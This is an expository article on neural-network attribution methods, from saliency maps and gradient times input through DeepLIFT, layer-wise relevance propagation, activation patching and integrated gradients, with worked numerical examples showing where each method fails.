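# Attribution methods for neural networks: gradients, integrated gradients and maximally activating inputs, and where they fail

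## What an attribution score claims

An attribution method takes one output of a neural network and divides it among the parts that produced it. The parts may be the pixels of a picture, the words of a prompt, or the intermediate values the network computes. Each part receives a number, called its attribution. People use these numbers to work out why a classifier mislabelled an image, to look for biases in a model, and to decide which few components of a language model to study more closely. Related methods start from one internal part of the network and look for the inputs that make it respond most strongly.

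The natural reading of an attribution of 0.8 for a word is that removing the word would lower the output by about 0.8. Some methods measure that drop and some estimate it. Others compute a number with a different meaning, although their heatmaps look much the same.

### The network as a function

Attribution methods treat the network as a function F that turns a list of numbers x = (x₁, …, xₙ), the input features, into one number. Real networks return many numbers: an image classifier produces a raw score, or logit, for each class, and a language model produces one for each token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. A final step, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities. The user therefore has to choose which number to explain, called the target score. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the field, uses the logit of one class.

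For language models, the difference between two logits is often a better quantity to attribute than a single logit. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) explains that many words, some nearly synonymous, compete for the next position, so attributions for one word mix grammatical reasons with reasons of meaning. Attributing the difference between the logits for "Paris" and "Rome" removes much of that mixture. A single logit also has no absolute scale, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

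Attribution methods can also score quantities inside the network, which are called units here. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual candidates in a transformer, the architecture behind current language models. A neuron is a single number inside a layer, and an attention head is a component that carries information from one token position to another. Both are hard to interpret. One neuron, for example, often responds to several unrelated things. The common explanation is that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, and store each concept as a direction across many neurons.

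Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to recover those directions. Researchers train a second, smaller network to rebuild a layer's activations from a large dictionary of directions, with only a few active at any time. Each direction is called a sparse autoencoder feature, which is different from an input feature. The rebuilding is imperfect. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which GPT-4, with a dictionary of 16 million directions inserted, predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. Attributions to these features leave out whatever the autoencoder failed to rebuild, unless the method scores that remainder separately.

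The gradient is the list of slopes of F. Its entry gᵢ = ∂F/∂xᵢ is the rate at which the target score changes when xᵢ changes very slightly and everything else stays fixed. One forward pass and one backward pass give the slopes for every input feature and every unit, because the backward pass applies the chain rule from the output back to the input. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) points out that direct measurement requires a separate forward pass for each unit, and that the gradient takes less computation but can miss units that matter. Most of the interest in gradients comes from this saving in computation.

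### Three questions and three families of methods

A doctor whose software labels a scan as diseased wants to know which pixels influenced the output, while a researcher looking for where a language model stores a fact wants to know which units did. The researcher then needs to learn what kind of input activates a promising unit. Attribution to pixels and attribution to units use the same mathematics, because the activations of one layer are the input to the layers after it. Describing a unit is a different task, because the description is supposed to hold for every input and an attribution concerns only one.

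Sharkey and colleagues sort the methods for explaining what makes a unit activate into three families:

- Highly activating dataset examples: run a dataset through the network, keep the inputs on which the unit's activation is highest, and look for what they have in common.
- Attribution methods: treat the unit's activation as the target score and measure or estimate how much each earlier quantity contributed to it. With the network's output as the target score, the same methods locate the units that affect the output.
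- Feature synthesis: construct an input by optimisation so that the unit activates strongly. Another name for this is activation maximisation.

According to the same review, many gradient-based methods give only a first-order approximation of the ideal attribution, and sometimes a poor one. A first-order approximation estimates the change in the target score by multiplying the gradient at a single point by the size of the change in the input. The warning applies fully to methods that use one gradient.

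A more accurate approximation would improve a single-gradient estimate, but the other methods have different weaknesses. Integrated gradients adds up gradients at many points between a baseline and the input, and recovers the total change in output exactly, apart from numerical error. This property is called completeness. How the method divides that total among the input features, and which path it follows from the baseline, are still open to question. Top-activating examples use no gradients, but a coincidence in the dataset can be mistaken for the cause of the activation. Activation maximisation uses gradients only to search for an input, and it can find one unlike anything the network met in training.

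### The linear case, where the answer is exact

Suppose F is a weighted sum, F(x) = b + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. To speak of a contribution one needs a reference input x′, the baseline. Subtracting gives

F(x) − F(x′) = w₁(x₁ − x′₁) + … + wₙ(xₙ − x′ₙ).

In a linear model, feature i contributes its weight times the difference between its value and its baseline value. The contributions add up to the difference between the input's score and the baseline's score. Setting any group of features back to their baseline values subtracts exactly the sum of their contributions from the score.

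*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona et al., 2017) gives the example of a model that predicts an investor's capital in ten years from two investments, C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂. The slopes are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar should go into the second investment. But if the investor has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the predicted capital is $115,000, of which the first contributes $105,000 and the second $10,000. The ranking by contribution is the reverse of the ranking by slope. Both are correct, because the slope measures the effect of a small further change, while the contribution measures how much of the predicted total comes from each investment. Heatmaps of raw gradients and heatmaps of contributions differ in the same way, and readers can't tell which they are seeing if the caption is only "importance".

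The $105,000 also depends on a baseline of zero, in which the investor put in nothing. If the baseline is instead an investor who already holds $100,000 in the first investment and nothing in the second, the first investment contributes zero. Images and text have no baseline as natural as an empty account. Sarpong and Commey's list of common choices includes an all-zero input, the average of the data, a sample from the training set and a blurred copy of the image. They conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions. They also warn against interpreting attributions as causes in the world. If removing a symptom from a patient's record lowers a model's output, this shows how the model uses the record, but not whether the symptom makes the patient ill.

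Once features interact, agreement between the methods breaks down even with the baseline fixed. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, use a toy score for recognising a study room:

F = 3·book + 2·desk·lamp·book,

where each variable is 1 if the object is present and 0 if it is absent. With all three present the score is 5. Removing the book costs 5, removing the desk costs 2 and removing the lamp costs 2, which makes 9 in total, because the one-at-a-time method counts the shared term three times. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, splits the shared term equally and gives the book 3⅔ and the other two ⅔ each, which adds up to 5. Nobody has mismeasured anything here. The numbers differ because one number per feature cannot record that three objects act together. Ancona and colleagues prove a general version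 for the five methods they compare: the attributions predict the effect of removing every possible group of features only if the model is linear or behaves as if it were, and in that case all five methods give the same numbers.

### What the gradient leaves out

For a function that is not linear, the Taylor expansion shows what a gradient captures and what it misses. If d is the change made to the input, then

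F(x + d) − F(x) = Σᵢ gᵢdᵢ + ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ Hᵢⱼdᵢdⱼ + R.

The sum of gᵢdᵢ is the first-order term, and it splits into one piece per feature. The double sum is the curvature term. Its coefficients Hᵢⱼ, which together form the Hessian matrix, measure how fast the slope in feature i changes as feature j changes. R is the remainder, which contains everything of third order and above.

If the variables in the study room example can take any value between 0 and 1, the slopes with all objects present are 5 for the book, 2 for the desk and 2 for the lamp. Removing only the lamp changes the score by −2, exactly as the first-order term predicts, because F is linear in the lamp's variable when the other objects stay fixed. For removing all three objects, the first-order prediction is −9, but the true change is −5, because the curvature term adds 6 and the remainder subtracts 2. First-order estimates can therefore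 be correct for removing each feature alone but badly wrong for removing them together.

The first-order term suffices when F is linear between x and x + d, or when d is small enough for the curvature not to matter. If the second derivative of F along the line from x to x + d never exceeds M in size, the error is at most ½·M·‖d‖², where ‖d‖ is the length of the change. But attribution rarely concerns small changes. Deleting a word or blacking out part of an image moves the input a long way, and the gradient at x may poorly predict how F changes over that distance. The gradient can even be zero where a larger change would affect the output, a condition called saturation.

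Many networks use the ReLU function, max(0, z), between layers. Singla, Wallace and colleagues (2019) note in *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* that the logits of such a network are exactly linear in the neighbourhood of almost every input. The Hessian of a logit is therefore zero almost everywhere, but the gradient can still be wrong about a large change, which carries the input into another linear piece with different slopes. Take F(x) = max(0, x) at x = 1, where the slope is 1. Based on the gradient, moving to x = −3 should lower the score by 4, but it lowers it by only 1. The whole error comes from the bend at zero, which does not affect the Hessian at x = 1. A Taylor expansion does not strictly apply across such a bend, and Deng and colleagues suggest reasoning about these networks with softplus, a smoothed version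 of ReLU, in its place.

Singla and colleagues tested whether curvature changes an explanation in practice. They computed explanations of the loss, the penalty used in training, which remains curved even where the logits are linear. On 1,000 ImageNet images, explanations with and without the Hessian were nearly the same when the classifier was confident, but could differ considerably when it was not. The comparison ignored overall scale, so it is evidence that the heatmap keeps its pattern, but it does not establish that the gradient predicts how much the score changes when someone removes part of the image.

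### Activation patching, the direct measurement

For an input feature, the obvious check on an estimate is to replace the feature with its baseline value and run the network again. Activation patching does the same for a unit. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save its activations.
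2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in" and record the output.
3. Run it on "The Colosseum is in" again, but overwrite one unit's activation with the value saved in step 1, and let all later layers recompute.

The target score here is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", and the patching effect is the score in step 3 minus the score in step 2. Zhang and Nanda divide this effect by the difference between the two prompts' scores, so 0 usually means the patch did nothing and 1 means it completely restored the "Paris" behaviour.

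If a is the unit's activation in step 2 and ã is the saved value, the first-order estimate of the patching effect is (ã − a)·∂F/∂a, with the slope taken in the Colosseum run. Attribution patching uses this estimate for all units at once. The estimate is judged against the measured effect, which also includes the curvature and the remainder. Each measurement still covers only one unit. Arora and colleagues observe that, because units interact, a complete causal account of n units would require patching every subset of them, which takes 2ⁿ forward passes.

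A patching effect also holds only for the chosen replacement value. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) show in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that this choice affects which units stand out. Patching into the Colosseum prompt from its Italian translation highlights units that track language, while patching from "The Louvre is in" highlights units that deal with the landmark. Units that behave identically on the original and replacement prompts, such as any that register that the answer should be a place, show no effect, however much the model depends on them.

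*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* lists other possible replacement values: the unit's average over many inputs, zero, and the value it takes when random noise is added to the input. It cautions that zeros and noise can push the model into states it never reaches in normal use. The choice can change the findings. In GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda patched the same layers on the same kind of factual prompts and varied only how they corrupted the second run. Random noise produced a clear peak of importance around layer 16, but swapping in another landmark produced no clear peak there. Across their settings, the noise peak was two to five times higher. They suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal mechanisms, but they do not call the noise results illusory. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, the swap gave the sharper peak.

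The direction of the patch also matters. A unit can be essential even if restoring it leaves the output unchanged, so *PatchLens* (2026), a paper on presenting these techniques to non-experts, makes too strong a claim when it treats an unchanged output as a sign that the relevant information lies elsewhere. Heimersheim and Nanda consider a part of the network that produces the answer only if units A and B both carry the right signal. Restoring A alone in the Colosseum run has no effect because B still carries the wrong signal, but overwriting A in the Eiffel Tower run breaks the answer. If either unit is enough by itself, restoring one brings back the answer, while overwriting one has no effect. A gap between a gradient estimate and a patching result therefore counts as an error of the estimate only if both use the same two prompts, the same replacement value and the same direction.

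## Gradients taken at a single input

Instead of using activation patching, researchers can score each feature by the slope of the target score at the input, which takes less compute. The methods below date from 2013 to 2017. Researchers still apply two of them, gradient times input and layer-wise relevance propagation, to language models.

### The gradient map

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, introduced the gradient map for deep image classifiers, under the name saliency map. It starts from an image and a class:

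1. Run the image through the network to get the logit of the class.
2. Run one backward pass to get the slope of that logit with respect to the red, green and blue value of each pixel.
3. For each pixel, keep the largest of the three slopes and drop its sign.

A score of 0.5 means that a tiny change in one of the pixel's colour values moves the logit up or down by about half as much. The score measures sensitivity, like the slopes in the investment example, rather than how much of the logit the pixel contributed.

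Gradient maps carry information about where objects are. Simonyan and colleagues used theirs to seed a colour-based segmentation, then drew a box around the result. They needed the segmentation because a map may cover only the most distinctive part of an object. In the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, this method had an error rate of 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner. Their network had been trained only on image labels, without boxes. The result shows that large gradients tend to fall on the object, but not that the network relied on those pixels.

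How a map looks also depends on how it is displayed. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, found that a few pixels have far larger gradients than the rest, and that a map may look almost entirely black unless the extreme values are capped. Dropping the gradients' signs gave clearer maps on ImageNet, where a ball may be darker or lighter than its background. The sign is useful for handwritten digits, which are always white on black. Ancona and colleagues object that without signs, a reader can't tell evidence for a class from evidence against it.

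### Gradient times input

Gradient times input multiplies each slope gᵢ by the feature's value xᵢ. The product gᵢxᵢ is the first-order estimate of how much the target score would fall if xᵢ were set to zero. The method therefore uses zero as its baseline, even if the user didn't intend to use one.

For a linear model with no constant term, gradient times input gives each feature's exact contribution. But any feature with a value of zero gets an attribution of zero. Smilkov and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises a black ball on a white background. If black is coded as 0, the map can never highlight the ball. Multiplying by the input also copies edges from the photograph into the map, which makes the map look sharper even where the gradients have no such edges.

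The function F = x₁·x₂ outputs 6 at the input (2, 3). Its slope is 3 in x₁ and 2 in x₂, so gradient times input gives 2·3 = 6 for x₁ and 3·2 = 6 for x₂. The total is 12, twice the output. As in the study room example, each 6 is the correct effect of removing that feature alone, but the total counts the shared term twice. For a product of five features, the total would be five times the output.

Constant terms, or biases, can also make attributions jump when the input barely changes. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, consider a unit that computes ReLU(x − 10). At x = 9.99, the output and the attribution are both 0. At x = 10.01, the output is only 0.01, but the slope is now 1, so gradient times input assigns 10.01 to x. The remaining −10 belongs to the bias, which a heatmap of input features does not show.

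Shrikumar and colleagues saw the effect in a network trained on simulated DNA sequences with short patterns inserted. The scores from gradient times input jumped once a stretch of DNA matched a pattern moderately well, but were nearly the same for moderate and strong matches. As a result, some weak matches received far too much importance.

### Saturation

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use a one-variable network to show how a gradient can miss a contribution altogether:

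f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x).

The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays at 1 after that. At x = 2 the slope is 0, so the gradient and gradient times input both give x a score of 0. Yet x is the only input, and moving it from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1. Sundararajan and colleagues propose a requirement, called sensitivity, that rules this out. If an input and its baseline differ in one feature and produce different outputs, that feature must receive a non-zero attribution.

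When a network has two inputs, saturation can also hide their effect from a test that removes one input at a time. Shrikumar and colleagues describe a network equivalent to 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), with both inputs equal to 1. The output is 1, and it stays at 1 if either input is set to 0, because the other input is enough. Setting both to 0 lowers it to 0. The gradient is zero, which correctly predicts the effect of removing one input but not the effect of removing both.

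The best-known case in a real network is in *Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features*, a post on the Unofficial Google Data Science blog by the researchers who developed integrated gradients. The post examines a photograph that an image classifier labelled "fireboat" with a probability of 0.999961. Gradient times input, summed over the whole image, was 0.000046, and the brightest parts of the map were pixels below a bridge, which seemed unrelated to the boat. The researchers then varied the image's brightness between black and its original level. Most of the rise in probability happened at low brightness. Above about 20% of full brightness the probability barely changed, and the gradient at the original image describes only that range.

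The flatness arises partly because they chose a probability as the target score. The slope of a probability p with respect to its log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), is p(1 − p), which here is about 0.00004. Attributing the log-odds instead would multiply every pixel's score by about 26,000, but the same pixels would stand out, including those below the bridge. It takes human judgement to call those pixels irrelevant, but not to see that the attributions leave almost the whole probability unexplained, because their sum is tiny.

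Saturation is more severe in some settings than in others. In a test on images of handwritten digits, Shrikumar and colleagues erased the pixels that each method ranked as most important for telling one digit from another. Gradient times input did about as well as integrated gradients, which is designed to cope with saturation. They took this as a sign that saturation is uncommon on that dataset.

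### Noise, and averaging it away

Gradient maps of deep networks often look like scattered dots with a faint outline of the object. The network may really depend on scattered pixels, but Smilkov and colleagues suggest that the gradient could instead be fluctuating sharply over tiny distances. They moved an image in a random direction, so slightly that the first and last versions looked identical and the network classified every version correctly. The gradient values for a single pixel still changed markedly along the way. Such jumps are unsurprising because a ReLU network is made up of many linear pieces.

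The fluctuation is worse in deeper networks. *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017), a paper on why some deep networks are hard to train, reports that the gradients of plain feedforward networks look more like white noise as layers are added.

*The Shattered Gradients Problem* reports that residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, greatly reduce the effect. Transformers also have these connections, so the problem may be less severe in language models than the noise seen in older image classifiers suggests.

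SmoothGrad, the method of Smilkov and colleagues, makes n copies of the image, adds fresh random noise to each, computes a gradient map for every copy and averages the maps:

M̂(x) = (1/n) Σₖ M(x + εₖ), with each εₖ drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

They found that a σ of 10% to 20% of the image's range of values worked well, and that going beyond 50 copies changed little. If the gradients keep their signs until after the averaging, SmoothGrad estimates how fast the mean score of the noisy copies changes when a pixel value shifts slightly, because the average of the slopes is the slope of the average. The result is still a sensitivity, but of a version of the network whose scores are blurred over nearby inputs.

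Averaging the gradient over noisy copies of the input does not fix saturation unless the noise is large enough to move the input out of the flat region. In the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 almost never takes x below 1, so the averaged gradient stays practically zero.

Smilkov and colleagues evaluated SmoothGrad by eye. They inspected 200 images and judged its maps more coherent than those of plain gradients or integrated gradients, but noted that there was no ground truth to check them against. They conjectured that the method works by averaging out sharp fluctuations in the gradient. Adding noise to a nearly white pixel can push its value beyond white, which never happens in a real image. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the noise left in SmoothGrad maps to these out-of-range values, reports that their proportion can reach 12.62%, and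 adapts the sampling to reduce it.

### Guided backpropagation

Other methods change the backward pass. In an ordinary backward pass, each ReLU receives a signal r from the layers above it. It passes r on if its input z was positive in the forward pass, and blocks it otherwise. The deconvolutional network, or deconvnet, ignores z and blocks r whenever r is negative. *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy et al., 2014) combined the two rules into guided backpropagation, which passes r on only if both z and r are positive.

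| Input z to the ReLU | Signal r from above | Gradient passes on | Deconvnet passes on | Guided backpropagation passes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| −2 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Springenberg and colleagues wanted pictures of what activates a high-level neuron, and discarding the negative signals made the pictures much cleaner. They state that the result is not a true gradient. Its values therefore do not measure sensitivity, and they do not add up to the output.

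A small network from Sundararajan and colleagues shows the cost:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)).

At (3, 1) the output is 1, and raising x₂ lowers it at a rate of 1. But guided backpropagation gives x₂ a score of zero, because it blocks the negative signal that reaches ReLU(x₂). It gives x₂ the same score at every other input, so a user looking for evidence against a class would never find x₂.

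The clean pictures are also poor evidence of what a classifier used to make its decision. Smilkov and colleagues found that guided backpropagation was the worst of the methods they compared at separating objects of two classes in the same image. Nie and Zhang (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, argue that this is because guided backpropagation and the deconvnet essentially recover parts of the input image, a process unrelated to the network's decision. Tests that randomise a network's weights check for this kind of failure directly. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in their review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, still list both methods, but call their failure to show negative influence a clear drawback.

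### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, distribute the output score backwards through the network, one layer at a time. Each unit's share is its relevance. The central constraint is that the relevances in every layer add up to the output score. Many distribution rules satisfy this, and Bach and colleagues define the method by its constraints instead of by a single algorithm.

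The basic rule divides a unit's relevance in proportion to what each input fed into it. If unit i has activation aᵢ and connects to unit k with weight wᵢₖ, then k passes back to i

Rₖ · aᵢwᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ.

Suppose k has a relevance of 8 and its two inputs contributed 6 and −2, which sum to 4. The inputs receive 8·6/4 = 12 and 8·(−2)/4 = −4, which add up to 8. The rule becomes unstable when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. If the contributions were 6 and −5.99, the first input would receive 600 times the relevance of k. A common version, ε-LRP, adds a small number ε to the size of the denominator to prevent this.

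Ancona and colleagues prove that ε-LRP is gradient times input with one substitution. At each nonlinearity, the backward pass multiplies by f(z)/z, the ratio of output to input, instead of the slope f′(z). For a ReLU, both quantities are 1 when z is positive and 0 when it is negative. In a network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs, ε-LRP therefore gives the same scores as gradient times input when ε is negligible and the denominator includes the bias.

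So ε-LRP does not fix saturation in such networks, although Sundararajan and colleagues group it with the methods that do. In f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, the ReLU outputs 0, so it adds nothing to the final sum and receives no relevance to pass back to x.

With other nonlinearities the two methods differ, because the ratio f(z)/z that ε-LRP uses in place of the slope can be far from the slope itself. A sigmoid outputs about 0.5 when its input is near zero, so at z = 0.01 the ratio is about 50, while the slope is about 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that ε-LRP gave no meaningful attributions in networks built from sigmoids or softplus functions, and they suspect that this ratio is the cause.

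The method is still in use. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) applies it to language models and computes the rule for linear layers using gradient times input. This calculation has no fraction, so it doesn't need ε, whose value is somewhat arbitrary and can distort the scores. Relevance patching, a correction to attribution patching, applies the same idea to hidden units.

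### DeepLIFT

Shrikumar and colleagues designed DeepLIFT to deal with saturation. The user chooses a baseline, which they call the reference, and runs it through the network to record every unit's activation. The backward pass then works with differences from those recorded values. For a nonlinearity with a single input, the Rescale rule replaces the slope by

Δy/Δx = (y − y′) / (x − x′),

where x′ and y′ are the values under the baseline. This is the slope of the straight line between two points on the curve. DeepLIFT multiplies these finite slopes along each route through the network, adds up the routes and multiplies the result by the change in the input feature.

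For f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), moving from the baseline 0 to the input 2 changes the ReLU's input from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0, so the finite slope is (−1)/(−2) = ½. The two minus signs in the formula cancel, so x's attribution is 2·½ = 1, the full rise in the output. In the network 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), with both inputs equal to 1, each input's attribution is ½. For ReLU(x − 10) at x = 10.01, x's attribution is 0.01, whereas gradient times input gives 10.01.

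The Rescale rule still has trouble with inputs that cancel inside a nonlinearity. For a network that computes the smaller of two numbers as x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the input (3, 1) gives an output of 1. Rescale assigns all of it to x₂, although the output would be 0 if either input were 0. Shrikumar and colleagues propose a second rule, RevealCancel, which measures the effect of the positive changes before and after the negative ones are applied and averages the two results. In this example, it assigns ½ to each input.

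Multiplication inside a network also causes errors. Ancona and colleagues use ReLU(x₁ − 1)·ReLU(x₂) to show that DeepLIFT can lose completeness. At (3, 2), with baseline (0, 0), the output is 4, but the Rescale rule combined with ordinary slopes for the product gives 4 to each input, for a total of 8. The product is counted twice, as in the x₁·x₂ example. Attention heads also multiply computed quantities, so applying DeepLIFT to a transformer requires an extra rule for products.

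### Two networks with the same function

Sundararajan and colleagues raise a more general objection to DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation. They compare the network f used above with a second one, g:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)).

The two differ internally when x₁ is below 1, but in that case both output 0. Their outputs are equal for every input. Applying each rule at (3, 1), where the output is 1, with (0, 0) as the baseline for DeepLIFT, gives these scores for x₁ and x₂:

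| Method | Scores for f | Scores for g |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1, −1 | 1, −1 |
| Gradient times input | 3, −1 | 3, −1 |
| Relevance propagation, bias in the denominator | 3, −1 | 3, −1 |
| Relevance propagation, no bias in the denominator | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 |

Ordinary gradients agree because, by the chain rule, multiplying and adding slopes through the layers always gives the slope of the whole function, however the layers are arranged. This isn't guaranteed for finite slopes, and the rule fails when a unit combines several inputs that change together. The formula that Sundararajan and colleagues use to illustrate the failure has only one quantity at each stage, so the intermediate differences cancel and the rule holds.

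In f, the last ReLU's input depends on both x₁ and x₂. That input goes from −1 to 1 and the output from 0 to 1, so the finite slope is ½, and DeepLIFT halves the contributions of both inputs, from 3 and −1 to 1.5 and −0.5. In g, an earlier ReLU depends only on x₁. Its input goes from −1 to 2 and its output from 0 to 2, for a slope of ⅔, while the last ReLU has a slope of 1. DeepLIFT therefore reduces only x₁'s contribution, from 3 to 2, and leaves x₂'s at −1. Both pairs of contributions add up to the output of 1, so completeness gives no reason to prefer either.

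Shrikumar and colleagues describe DeepLIFT as a fast approximation of Shapley values. The Shapley values here are 1.5 and −0.5, so DeepLIFT is exact for f and off by 0.5 on each input for g.

Sundararajan and colleagues call the missing property implementation invariance, which requires networks with identical outputs for all inputs to receive identical attributions. They point out that training can reach either of two equivalent sets of weights, depending on its random starting point. Scores that depend on a network's internal structure may be acceptable for studying the mechanism inside that network. They are harder to defend as descriptions of how the output depends on the inputs, since no experiment on the inputs could distinguish f from g. Integrated gradients avoids the problem because it uses only ordinary gradients. Its path from the baseline also leads out of the flat regions where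 a single gradient is zero.

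## Integrated gradients

In the fireboat photograph, the gradient was almost zero at the original image but not at darker versions of it. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017, averages the gradient over every point on the straight line between a baseline and the input. The resulting attributions add up to the difference in target score between the input and the baseline, even if F is flat at the input.

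### The formula and the procedure

For an input x and a baseline x′, the attribution of feature i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ gᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα,

where gᵢ = ∂F/∂xᵢ is the slope in feature i. The number α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The integral is the average slope along the line, and the factor in front of it is the distance that feature i travels. If the input is a photograph and the baseline is a black image, the line consists of the same photograph at every brightness from zero to full.

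In practice, software replaces the integral with a Riemann sum, an average over m points:

IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · (1/m) Σₖ gᵢ(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)), for k = 1, …, m.

The procedure is as follows:

1. Choose the target score F and a baseline x′. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline whose score is near zero, such as a black image.
2. Choose a number of steps m and construct the m interpolated inputs x′ + (k/m)(x − x′).
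3. Run a forward and a backward pass on each one to get the gradient there.
4. For each feature, average its m slopes.
5. Multiply each average by xᵢ − x′ᵢ.
6. Add up the attributions and compare the sum with F(x) − F(x′). If the two differ by more than about 5%, increase m and repeat.

For text, the input features are the numbers in each token's embedding, the vector that represents the token inside the network. A token's attribution is the sum of the attributions for those numbers. Most of the interpolated points between the baseline and the input don't match the embedding of any real token.

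The attributions are in the same units as the target score, so users can add them up by group. Sundararajan and colleagues did this for a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a biological target. For one molecule, pairs of bonded atoms accounted for 46% of the score and all other pairs for −3%. In a related network, several atoms received identical attributions although they were bonded to different neighbours. The researchers traced this to a flaw in the architecture, which made all atoms of the same type with the same kinds of bonds contribute identically. This is stronger evidence that the method is useful than a plausible heatmap, because they could confirm the flaw by inspecting the network.

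### Why the attributions add up

Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Let h(α) = F(x′ + α(x − x′)) be the score at position α on the line, so that h(0) = F(x′) and h(1) = F(x). As α increases, feature i changes at the constant rate xᵢ − x′ᵢ. By the chain rule, the score therefore changes at the rate

h′(α) = Σᵢ gᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) · (xᵢ − x′ᵢ).

Integrating the rate of change from 0 to 1 gives the total change:

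F(x) − F(x′) = ∫₀¹ h′(α) dα = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ gᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα = Σᵢ IGᵢ(x).

For f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), with input 2 and baseline 0, the gradient at the input is 0. The point at position α on the line from baseline to input is x = 2α, so the slope is 1 for α below ½ and 0 after that. The average slope is ½, and the attribution is 2·½ = 1, which equals the full rise in the output from f(0) = 0 to f(2) = 1.

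For F = x₁·x₂, with input (2, 3) and baseline (0, 0), the point at position α along the path is (2α, 3α). The slope in x₁ equals x₂, which is 3α and averages 1.5, so x₁'s attribution is 2·1.5 = 3. The slope in x₂ is 2α, which averages 1, so x₂'s attribution is 3·1 = 3. The attributions add up to 6, the correct output, whereas gradient times input gave 12. For ReLU(x₁ − 1)·ReLU(x₂) at (3, 2), integrated gradients assigns 2⅔ to x₁ and 1⅓ to x₂, which add up to the output of 4, whereas DeepLIFT's scores add up to 8.

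The proof requires the gradient to exist at almost every point on the line. A ReLU network has no gradient at its bends, but the line usually crosses a bend at a single point, which doesn't affect the integral. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives an exception. The function max(x₁, x₂) bends wherever x₁ = x₂, so the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) lies entirely on the bend and the integral is undefined. Software still returns an answer, which depends on how the programmer wrote the function. Under the usual convention that ReLU has slope 0 at zero, x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) assigns everything to x₂, while the equivalent formula x₁ + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) assigns everything to x₁. With softplus in place of ReLU, each input receives ½. Such ties are rare in real data, but they can occur when two features have identical values in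 both the baseline and the input.

### How many gradients are enough

For the product x₁·x₂, a Riemann sum with m steps gives each attribution as 3·(1 + 1/m) instead of 3. The error is 5% at m = 20 and 100% at m = 1, because a single step uses only the gradient at the input, which with a zero baseline gives gradient times input. Sampling the middle of each step instead of its end would be exact here even with one step, because the gradient grows linearly along the path.

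Sundararajan and colleagues report that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the true difference. They used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model, which they describe as highly nonlinear. Later measurements suggest that the lower end of that range is often too low. Swain and Singhi (2024), in *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation*, measured the gap on about 40,000 ImageNet images with the classifier InceptionV3:

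| Steps | Average gap, as a share of F(x) − F(x′) |
|---|---|
| 16 | 70.8% |
| 32 | 37.4% |
| 64 | 16.6% |
| 128 | 6.6% |

The gradients changed fastest at about 10% of full brightness, where the picture first became recognisable to the network. Evenly spaced steps place few points there. Choosing the points to suit the network cut the gap to 40.4% at 16 steps, but made almost no difference at 128 steps.

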